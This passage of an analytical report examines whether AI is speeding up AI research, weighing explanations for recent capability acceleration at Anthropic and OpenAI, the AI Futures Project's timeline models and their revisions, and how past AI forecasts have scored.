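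METR's account of Anthropic partly agrees with nostalgebraist's. METR thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later. If Anthropic's pace stayed roughly constant after the break in its trend, as nostalgebraist believes, the gain from reinforcement learning must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That would be a coincidence, but it is hard to rule out with so few observations.

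OpenAI's pretraining loss may have its own one-time explanation. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together, and gw dates that model to around March 2026, close to the break. In this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used computing power it could not exploit before.

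gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat. It fits the nearly flat trend before 2026. GPT-4.5 fits too, because that larger model had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5, as Mowshowitz reads the chart. A backlog at OpenAI doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the less pronounced change there is what one would expect if part of OpenAI's break was peculiar to OpenAI.

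### Compute and benchmark tuning

Companies increase their training compute every year, so compute can explain faster progress only if it began to grow faster. METR is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the speedup at Anthropic. This also makes it less likely that the speedup came from one unusually large training run that brought forward several years of compute growth.

However, companies also use compute to test ideas before they train a finished model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% estimate overstates AI's contribution because it leaves out these experiments. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, companies have a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. In Tadepalli's model, doubling both research labour and experimental compute doubles the rate of progress, with compute contributing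 45% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. After this adjustment, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half, so Anthropic's pace without AI would have been at least about 1.45 times the old one.

Tadepalli infers the growth in experimental compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. The division of credit between AI and compute is also partly a matter of definition, because if Anthropic bought compute to keep up with more productive researchers, AI indirectly caused the purchase. The division still matters for a forecast because a company can run many more copies of an AI researcher almost immediately, but the chips for their experiments cost money and take time to arrive.

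Benchmark tuning is harder to rule out. Companies train their models on tasks that resemble popular tests, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. METR's assessment covers well-specified tasks, and METR says the connection to broader real-world ability is uncertain. It also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the latest scores less reliable. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML and the slow growth Naam found in OpenAI's internal time horizon both fit this explanation.

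The gains may still be real. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming and mathematics without helping as much elsewhere. If that happened, Epoch AI measured a real acceleration, but mainly in those fields rather than in AI capabilities generally. OpenAI's loss figures are also harder to improve through ordinary benchmark tuning, because they measure how well a model predicts code it has not seen.

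### AI doing the research

Anthropic reports that each of its engineers added roughly the same amount of code to its projects from 2021 to 2024, and that the amount began to climb in 2025 and rose more steeply in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code. If METR is right, the pace of capabilities progress only doubled while code output rose eightfold.

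The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of research feedback from that of reinforcement learning. Better training produces AI agents that write more code and also raises benchmark scores, so code output and scores would rise together even if the extra code did nothing to speed up research. METR's interviews and internal data could help distinguish the two effects, but much of that evidence is not public.

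AI's effect on progress should also be delayed, because researchers must first adopt a model, run new experiments and train the next model on the results. dprkay expects a fairly long gap between a model becoming available and its effect on progress. If so, Mythos cannot have caused a change in pace that began in October 2025. This supports METR's view that other factors probably mattered more at first.

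METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". This is compatible with the 80% estimate, because AI can speed up a team considerably by writing code and running experiments under human direction. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for this too.

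### One recent slope and several futures

These causes could all have operated at once. They fit the recent past about equally well, but later observations would differ depending on which is the main one.

| Main cause | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Progress slows once its share of compute can't rise much further. Companies that adopted it late get a speed-up of their own. |
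| A backlog of pretraining work | OpenAI's loss goes back to falling slowly, and other companies never show a comparable break. |
| More compute for experiments | The pace follows spending on experiments and slows if money or chips run short. |
| Benchmark tuning | Scores keep rising on familiar tests, while new tests and untargeted work improve more slowly. |
| Research feedback | The pace keeps rising at companies with strong internal models, even without faster growth in compute. |

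The table below shows how much future progress depends on the cause of the speedup. It treats METR's figure of 1.9 as exact and measures progress in years at Anthropic's pace before October 2025. In the first row, the gain was temporary and has just run out, so the old pace returns. In the second, the pace stays at 1.9 times the old pace. In the third, research feedback multiplies the pace by 1.9 again over each following year, an assumption chosen only to illustrate continued acceleration.

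| Future pace | Progress after 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old rate | 0.25 years | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Stays at 1.9 times the old rate | 0.5 years | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |
| Rises 1.9-fold each year | 0.5 years | 2.7 years | 7.7 years |

Over three months, continued feedback gives almost the same result as a constant faster pace. Over two years, it gives about twice as much progress as the constant faster pace, and nearly four times as much as a return to the old pace. Even a temporary speedup has a lasting effect. One year at 1.9 times the old pace brings every later milestone forward by about 11 months, even if the old pace then returns for good.

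New data would reveal a return to the old rate fairly soon. dprkay puts the recent trend in AECI scores at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. After three months, a return to the old rate would leave scores about 3 points below where a constant faster pace would put them. Continued feedback would leave them only about 0.6 points above that level, which is less than the 1.6 or 1.7 points separating what dprkay takes to be versions of the same model. After a year, feedback would make a difference of about 12 points. People outside the company would probably see it later, since some of the models that count against a simple jump at Mythos were internal.

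## How AI timeline models turn a trend into a date

The date when AI could take over AI research depends heavily on what caused the recent speed-up. Researchers estimate such dates with timeline models. They choose a measure of progress, decide what level counts as the milestone, extend the trend to that level, and allow for AI speeding up research. Each step assumes that something stays the same.

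The AI Futures Project, which also wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has published one of the most detailed of these models. It released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 and updated its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. Three of the model's milestones come up repeatedly:

- **Automated Coder:** a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
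- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI matches the best human researchers, and the company no longer needs any of them.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.

### Choosing a measure and a milestone

Older models based their forecasts on computing power. In 1988 Hans Moravec compared how many operations computers and the human brain perform each second, and predicted human-level AI by 2010. A 2020 report by Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain, and gave a median date of 2050. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the project's account of its own model, argues that benchmark results are now better evidence than comparisons with the brain, and uses METR's time horizon as its measure.

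This assumes the relationship between the measure and the real ability will last. Naam's much shorter horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google suggest this relationship may already be changing.

The modeller must also decide what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, wondered in December whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. Using a single threshold assumes that the milestone corresponds to the same horizon however future models are built.

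Survey estimates of AI timelines depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. In one survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology, which explains some of the gap. Even when the definition stayed the same, changing the wording of the question moved the estimates by 10 to 15 years.

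### Extending the trend

If the measure doubles every D months, it will grow from its present value, h, to the milestone, M, in D · log₂(M/h) months. The table starts from an 80% horizon of one hour, roughly where the best models were in late 2025, and uses a work year of 2,000 hours. In the last column, the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

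| Horizon required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | 5.5 months at first, then 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 41 months | 30 months | 30 months |
| 1 working year | 60 months | 44 months | 38 months |
| 3 working years | 69 months | 50 months | 40 months |
| 100 working years | 97 months | 70 months | 46 months |

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead changed both the doubling time and the required horizon in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo shortened his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, because of new models and METR's revised tasks. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. In the table, his two changes reduce the wait from 69 months to 44. The faster doubling accounts for about 19 of those 25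 months. The other six come from the lower requirement, which reflects a new judgement about how good an AI has to be rather than a change in the trend.

Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved by less than that, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because the full model includes other factors besides the trend. In the model, growth in compute and staff can slow down, which delays the milestone, and AI can speed up research, which brings it forward. Time horizons can also grow faster than exponentially even without AI speeding up research.

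The project gives a theoretical reason for the last of these. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon becomes infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches in finite time. Critics of the project's earlier model objected that assuming a curve that does reach infinity builds in an early date. Such a curve passes every milestone before the date it reaches infinity, however high the milestone. In the table's last column, raising the requirement from one month to 100 years adds only 16 months to the forecast, compared with 56 at a constant 5.5-month doubling time. The forecast then depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the chosen requirement. The theoretical argument also doesn't establish that growth is already faster than exponential, or how sharply it will accelerate.

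The project replied that users of its online model can select exponential or slower growth instead. Kokotajlo also reported that with plain exponential growth, the December model's date for an Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 with a doubling time of about four months. He leaned against treating the recent speed-up as evidence of faster-than-exponential growth, because other benchmarks had sped up too, including some with no theoretical reason to go to infinity, and the growth of reinforcement learning was a plausible temporary cause.

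As a rule of thumb, the project expects a trend to last about as long as it has lasted already. METR's series goes back to 2019, so at the end of 2025 the rule supported extending the trend to about 2032. The faster trend began only in 2024, so the rule would have extended it to about the end of 2027.

### Coding uplift and revenue as alternatives

By August the project was looking for a measure with a clearer endpoint. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that disagreements about the shape of the curve lead to very different dates. They now gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

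An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The threshold matters less here than for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. The starting value is uncertain and affects the date more. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an informal survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2 and probably underestimated the true figure. With the other two estimates unchanged, starting from 4 gives September 2027, and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030. Todd doubted the staff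 survey in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* because METR had earlier found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Todd also reports Greenblatt's estimate that AI had made labour about 1.6 times as productive.

The project's third measure was the revenue of the leading AI company. In December it had tried a cruder version, which assumed that revenue of about $20 billion a year would keep growing 4.1-fold annually and reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. In August it linked revenue to capability instead, because revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This version assumes that customer spending will keep rising with capability at the same rate, and it still requires a guess about how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in.

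All three measures gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters before anyone calculated the results. Still, the same people chose the parameters for all three measures and put them into the same model of research feedback, so an error in that model would affect every date.

The forecasters adjusted the model's output for things it leaves out, such as shortages of training data and unknown mistakes. The table gives their final forecasts for an Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

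| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They agreed fairly closely on the earliest plausible dates, but their latest ones were 40 years apart.

### Research feedback

A simple growth model shows what research feedback adds. Let A be a company's software efficiency, so that doubling A has the same effect as doubling the compute used for training. Then

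growth rate of A = L^α · C^(1−α) / A^β

where L is research labour, C is the compute available for experiments, and α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labour relative to compute. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Without help from AI, the company hires more people and buys more chips, and this growth in L and C can offset the rising difficulty and keep progress steady.

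Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive and then stops improving. If α is ½, the growth rate doubles at once, but the company also uses up the easier ideas faster. With β = 1 and software efficiency previously tripling each year, growth a year later is only 1.2 times its original rate. The project's model for *AI 2027* omitted this slowdown and treated a permanent doubling of research productivity as a permanent doubling of the rate of progress.

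For acceleration to continue, AI has to keep adding labour as it improves. Suppose that each 1% rise in A adds m% to research labour, while compute stays fixed. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(αm − β), so progress keeps accelerating only if

αm > β

With α = ½ and β = 1, m must be greater than 2 for each doubling of software efficiency to take less time than the one before. If m is 3, each doubling takes 71% as long as the previous one, and if m is 1.5, it takes 19% longer. A company below the threshold can still speed up if it keeps buying chips at a steady rate, but its progress eventually settles at a constant, faster pace.

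The stability assumption here is that α, β and m stay the same while AI develops abilities nobody has yet observed. Small changes in these values determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

The more detailed AI Futures Model separates coding from *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. With Lifland's median parameters, if only taste improved once AI was doing all the research, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got shorter. The *AI 2027* model assumed that each doubling would take about 0.7 times as long as the last.

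That was one of several revisions in December 2025 that moved the model's forecasts later. With Lifland's parameters, the median date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder, moved back five years. Weaker research feedback accounted for about two of those years, partly because the project had fixed a programming bug and added a missing allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. Including experiment compute, assuming slower growth in compute and staff, and updating the parameter estimates each added about a year. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, changes to the modelling had moved the forecasts more than new evidence about AI had.

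### How much labour it takes to double progress

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backward from that estimate to ask how much faster researchers must be working to produce such a change.

Capability depends on both training compute and software. METR did not think training compute had begun to grow faster, so software progress must have more than doubled for the overall rate of progress to double. If software and compute had each contributed half of the earlier growth, software would have to advance three times as fast as before; if software had contributed two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, which also allows for METR's uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

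Software progress depends on both labour and compute, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra treats the two as about equally important, which means α = ½ in the equation above. Making software progress two or three times as fast with no extra compute then takes about 4 to 9 times as much labour, because the labour needed grows with the square of the speedup.

That is enough when the speed-up begins, but the difficulty of finding new ideas then rises faster than before, while the human workforce grows at its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace. With the numbers used earlier (β = 1 and a threefold annual gain), a labour uplift that starts at 4 has to reach 10 after five months. Cotra's estimate of the uplift needed by now is also about 10, though she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. She means that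 each researcher works ten times as fast, which would achieve more than having ten times as many researchers, because people working in parallel duplicate effort and wait for one another.

An uplift of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. It also fits reasonably well with Greenblatt's April estimate, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast if researchers worked four times as fast. At the time, Greenblatt thought a fourfold uplift very unlikely.

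Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such numbers implausible. Tadepalli had earlier used Greenblatt's model to attribute most of Anthropic's speed-up to a sevenfold labour uplift, but then worked out that a company with that uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. The 98% figure follows if a team's output rises with the square root of its size, because making everyone seven times faster is then equivalent to having 49 times as many people.

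OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using the best AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3 and overall progress 10% to 12% faster. However, the question compared the best AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. They also come from a different company. The large difference between the results of the two ways of asking is still a reason to distrust self-reported multiples of 10 or 12.

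If Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster than before, as Tadepalli argues, then a smaller labour uplift would also be enough to explain METR's result. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI.

### Davidson's three stages and the compute bottleneck

The researcher Tom Davidson separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's findings. AI may take over AI research sooner than expected, and progress may keep accelerating after it does. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the evidence strong for the first and moderate for the second, which depends on three stages of a loop:

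- Better AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour.
- More labour produces more research effort in total. The evidence made Davidson only slightly more confident here, since a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold research back.
- More research effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks this is a little stronger than before, because reinforcement learning turned out to make progress easier.

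In the growth model these stages correspond to m, α and 1/β, and acceleration continues if their product is greater than 1. If progress really did speed up recently, some part of the loop must have been stronger than expected. Davidson points out that anyone who doubts AI caused the speed-up should therefore become more confident in the last stage instead.

The argument from compute bottlenecks concerns the middle stage. The equation above lets extra labour make up for scarce compute without limit, but an AI company with a million brilliant researchers and no chips would get little done. Economists allow for this with a formula in which each input becomes less useful when the other is scarce:

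research effort = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is close to zero, the result is almost the same as before. The more negative ρ is, the worse the bottleneck. The table sets compute at 1 and shows how much research effort increases when only labour grows.

| Labour multiplied by | No bottleneck (ρ near 0) | Mild bottleneck (ρ = −0.2) | Strong bottleneck (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
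| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 2 |

Davidson argues that the recent speed-up rules out a strong bottleneck, because labour produced a large gain while compute kept growing at its old rate. The speed-up doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later, which Davidson always considered more likely. The table shows that a mild bottleneck removes little of the gain with ten times the labour but two-thirds of it with 1,000 times the labour, so the recent evidence can't settle whether one is coming.

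Even the case against a strong bottleneck holds only if compute growth did not speed up. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic accelerated its spending on experiments, the past year was not a clean test of what labour can do by itself. Another possible limit, raised by Davidson, is that some new algorithms may become useful only in larger training runs. A company couldn't discover those without more chips, however many AI researchers it had.

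Davidson concludes that the feedback loop may or may not keep accelerating progress. Even if it doesn't, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

### The November update

METR's report surprised the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, removed the part that METR did not attribute to AI, and inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

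All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates of the group, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

They reached these forecasts after comparing several extrapolations, each of which holds something different constant.

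| Method | What stays the same | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the improvement in AI's research taste | The recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | The growth rate of the uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | The rate at which tasks become more automated | Late 2027 |
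| Extend the gain in research speed from each ECI point | The rate at which that gain increases | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple feedback model | Feedback strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more compute | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | The model's structure and its original ranges for the parameters | February 2027 |

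The July date in the first row becomes September when the calculation includes uncertainty about the parameters. In the fourth row, the date is July if the calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing meaningful a year ago, and December if it uses the speed-ups that staff reported.

The medians and central dates differ by about 16 months, a modest spread given how different the methods are. But most of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic covering roughly the same year, so a mistake in that evidence would move several of the dates together. The simple extrapolations of research taste, reported uplift and task automation leave out further speed-up from research feedback, so their dates would tend to be too late if that feedback is strong. Relying on self-reported uplift may instead make a date too early.

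Lifland and colleagues got the February date by running the model with many combinations of parameters and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In these runs, AI typically has better research taste than the simple extrapolation assumes, about equal to that of a median human researcher by September 2026. The runs also include the further speed-up from automating more of the work.

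When the forecasters also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. Most runs that reached 1.7 in November had a speed-up below 1.2 in May, so AI's contribution grew faster in them than in the runs that met the added condition. A simple exponential illustrates the effect. If the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) rose from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, it doubled every 3.3 months, and AI would make progress five times as fast after about eight more months. If it rose from 0.1, it doubled every 2.1 months, and progress would be five times as fast after only about five more months.

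This method treats the estimated speed-up of 1.7 as correct. The model had given such a speed-up a very low probability, so the model may be wrong or the estimate may be too high. The forecasters looked for flaws in the model's parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion, and METR's wide margin of uncertainty allows for a lower figure. When a measurement is noisy and a model strongly favors a lower number, the best estimate normally lies between the two. Filtering instead bases the whole forecast on runs that were improbable under the model, where its assumptions are hardest to check.

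Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders stress-test influential AI timeline models, as they would climate or economic models, by challenging core assumptions and comparing predictions with outcomes. The AI Futures Project makes such testing easier by publishing its parameters and admitting its errors, but it has mostly had to find the flaws itself.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and notes that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can move dates greatly. Tadepalli is more sceptical, noting that Google DeepMind's public models caught up with the leaders' in late 2026 although its reported research automation resembled OpenAI's more than Anthropic's. If better internal AI gave a company a decisive research advantage, a rival with weaker models should have fallen further behind.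 The comparison covers only public models, though, and Tadepalli accepts that an internal gap probably remains.

Tadepalli also objects to assuming that a Superhuman AI Researcher would soon lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field. The AI Futures Model converts ability in AI research into general ability, and the project itself calls this part of the model very rough. People who expect a long delay usually argue that AI will lack data from fields where progress is slow to observe or hard to score. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, so its findings give no direct evidence about how long the delay would be.

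## How AI forecasts based on past trends have scored

Nobody can score the timeline models' main forecasts yet, because most of their dates fall in 2027 or later. But many shorter-range forecasts of benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue can now be scored. Most of these were too low, a few by a very wide margin. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate, and some well-known predictions were too high.

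### The forecasts and the outcomes

Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast what AI would do in 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Most of the forecasters were junior AI professionals who found the survey through social media or a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a more senior group. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, regularly surveys 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events. One question is about FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days.

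The writer Benjamin Todd joined that panel in August 2025. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts by him and several other groups with what had happened by October 2026. Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast METR's time horizon in January 2026 and corrected the forecast within weeks in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports longer-range forecasts from a December 2024 survey.

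The AI Futures Project has scored its own *AI 2027* scenario twice, first in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and again in August, when Lifland and colleagues updated their timelines.

| Forecaster | When | What | Median and range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | Around end of 2024 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | Around end of 2024 | SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
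| AI Digest survey | Around end of 2024 | Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | Around end of 2024 | OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey | Around end of 2024 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI able to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | 2026 |
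| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Overall pace of events | One path, no range | 70% to 90% as fast |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | FrontierMath, 2030 | 75%; 23% of experts expected at least 90% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 60% chance; middle half of experts, 30% to 81% | Happened in 2026 |
| Most LEAP forecasters | Since mid-2025 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
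| Superforecasters | Since mid-2025 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd | Since mid-2025 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours; about 5 to 9 | On track in October 2026 |
| Todd | Since mid-2025 | Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Undecided, possibly too high |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours; 15 to 40 (20th to 80th percentile) | About 40 hours by November |
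| Cotra | Early 2026 | The same, corrected | Over 100 hours | About 40 hours by November |

The AI Digest group forecast benchmark scores well. Its median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, where the median forecast was 1.1 and the best score was 1.13. But the survey's timing helped the FrontierMath forecast considerably. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI's o3 then scored 24% while people were still answering. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's score was already above the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before its release.

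LEAP's experts did much worse when they forecast FrontierMath several years ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that their median forecasts were scores of 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Models passed both within a year of the panel's first report. Members of the public had expected only 50% by 2030. Todd forecast 97% for 2030, which was more optimistic than most, but models came within three points of that more than three years early.

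### Mathematics

The largest miss also concerned mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute selected seven questions, the Millennium Prize Problems, as the most important unsolved ones, and by late 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes problems, about the equations of fluid flow, and the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, among the problems that people resolved in 2026 with substantial help from AI. The Navier–Stokes solution came in September and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, about 28 years before the researchers' median date.

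The survey's wording doesn't explain the size of the forecast's error. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition, which asked researchers when it would be feasible for AI to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as a Millennium Prize problem. Feasible meant that a lab with top resources could do it in less than a year if it decided to try. The survey has kept most of its task questions nearly unchanged since 2016. If the 2024 edition used the same definition, AI may have met it as early as late 2025. In the researchers' favour, the question was about what AI could do, and people contributed to the 2026 proofs. That might justify a difference of a few years, but not 28.

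The 2054 date for a Millennium Prize problem was never very firm, because answers depended on how the question was framed. In 2023 about 250 people answered each task question. Half of them gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The rest gave the probability of reaching it within fixed numbers of years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. Halving the wait for a Millennium Prize problem would still have put the date at about 2039.

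The surveyed researchers were far too pessimistic on this question, although Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

LEAP asked about the same milestone but only required AI to "substantially assist" in a solution. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027, partly because solving hard problems with known answers seemed much easier than having new ideas. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so one solution can't prove these forecasts wrong, but it can help to choose between forecasters. A quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter 10% or less, so the outcome favours the first group over the second by at least five to one.

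### Why so many forecasts were too low

In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd now attributes much of the forecasting error to that uncertainty. Forecasters who extended the older trend underestimated almost everything.

AI forecasters have long expected fast trends to slow down. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that spending on the largest AI training runs would grow by about 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's extrapolation of past growth gave 34% to 91%. Hadshar, who compared the two, quotes one team's reasoning that very rapid improvement is hard to sustain and usually reverts to the mean. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, below Epoch AI's estimate of $60 million for 2023.

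Many of Todd's early forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Mixing old and new data is defensible when a forecaster suspects the trend has changed, but the forecast is likely to miss because progress tends to follow one trend or the other. The forecaster needs a range wide enough to include both.

Cotra's January forecast was closer to the old trend than to the new one. She reasoned that the long-run doubling time implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised this to 24 because the recent pace might be faster. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Extending that rate from Opus 4.5's original estimate of 289 minutes gives about 62 hours. Her forecast was below 35 hours, the midpoint between 20 and 62 on a logarithmic scale. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is at the top of her range, and she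 had put the chance of a higher result at only one in five.

Cotra's correction now looks too high. She made it after METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. The model could also complete 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Growing from 12 hours to 100 by the end of the year requires a doubling about every 108 days. That is almost exactly the rate METR reported in November, so her growth rate was probably about right and her starting value too high. She had warned against taking the 12 hours literally because the estimate was so imprecise. The comparison is rough because the year isn't quite over and METR has since changed its tasks.

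Benchmark scores cause a different kind of error because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. Todd had treated a rise from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%, when a rise from 10% to about 20% would have been a better match. If steady progress doubles a model's odds (the ratio of successes to failures) in each period, a score of 2% becomes 4%, 10% becomes 18%, 50% becomes 67% and 90% becomes 95%, so the score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

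On FrontierMath, the accuracy of a forecast depends on both the scale and the starting score. The best score rose from 2% before o3 to 40.7% about a year later. Extending that rise for another nine months as a straight line gives 70%, while extending the growth in the odds gives about 90%, close to the actual score of 94%. If the trend starts from o3's 24% instead, the two methods give 53% and 55%, so the choice of scale hardly matters and both forecasts are far too low.

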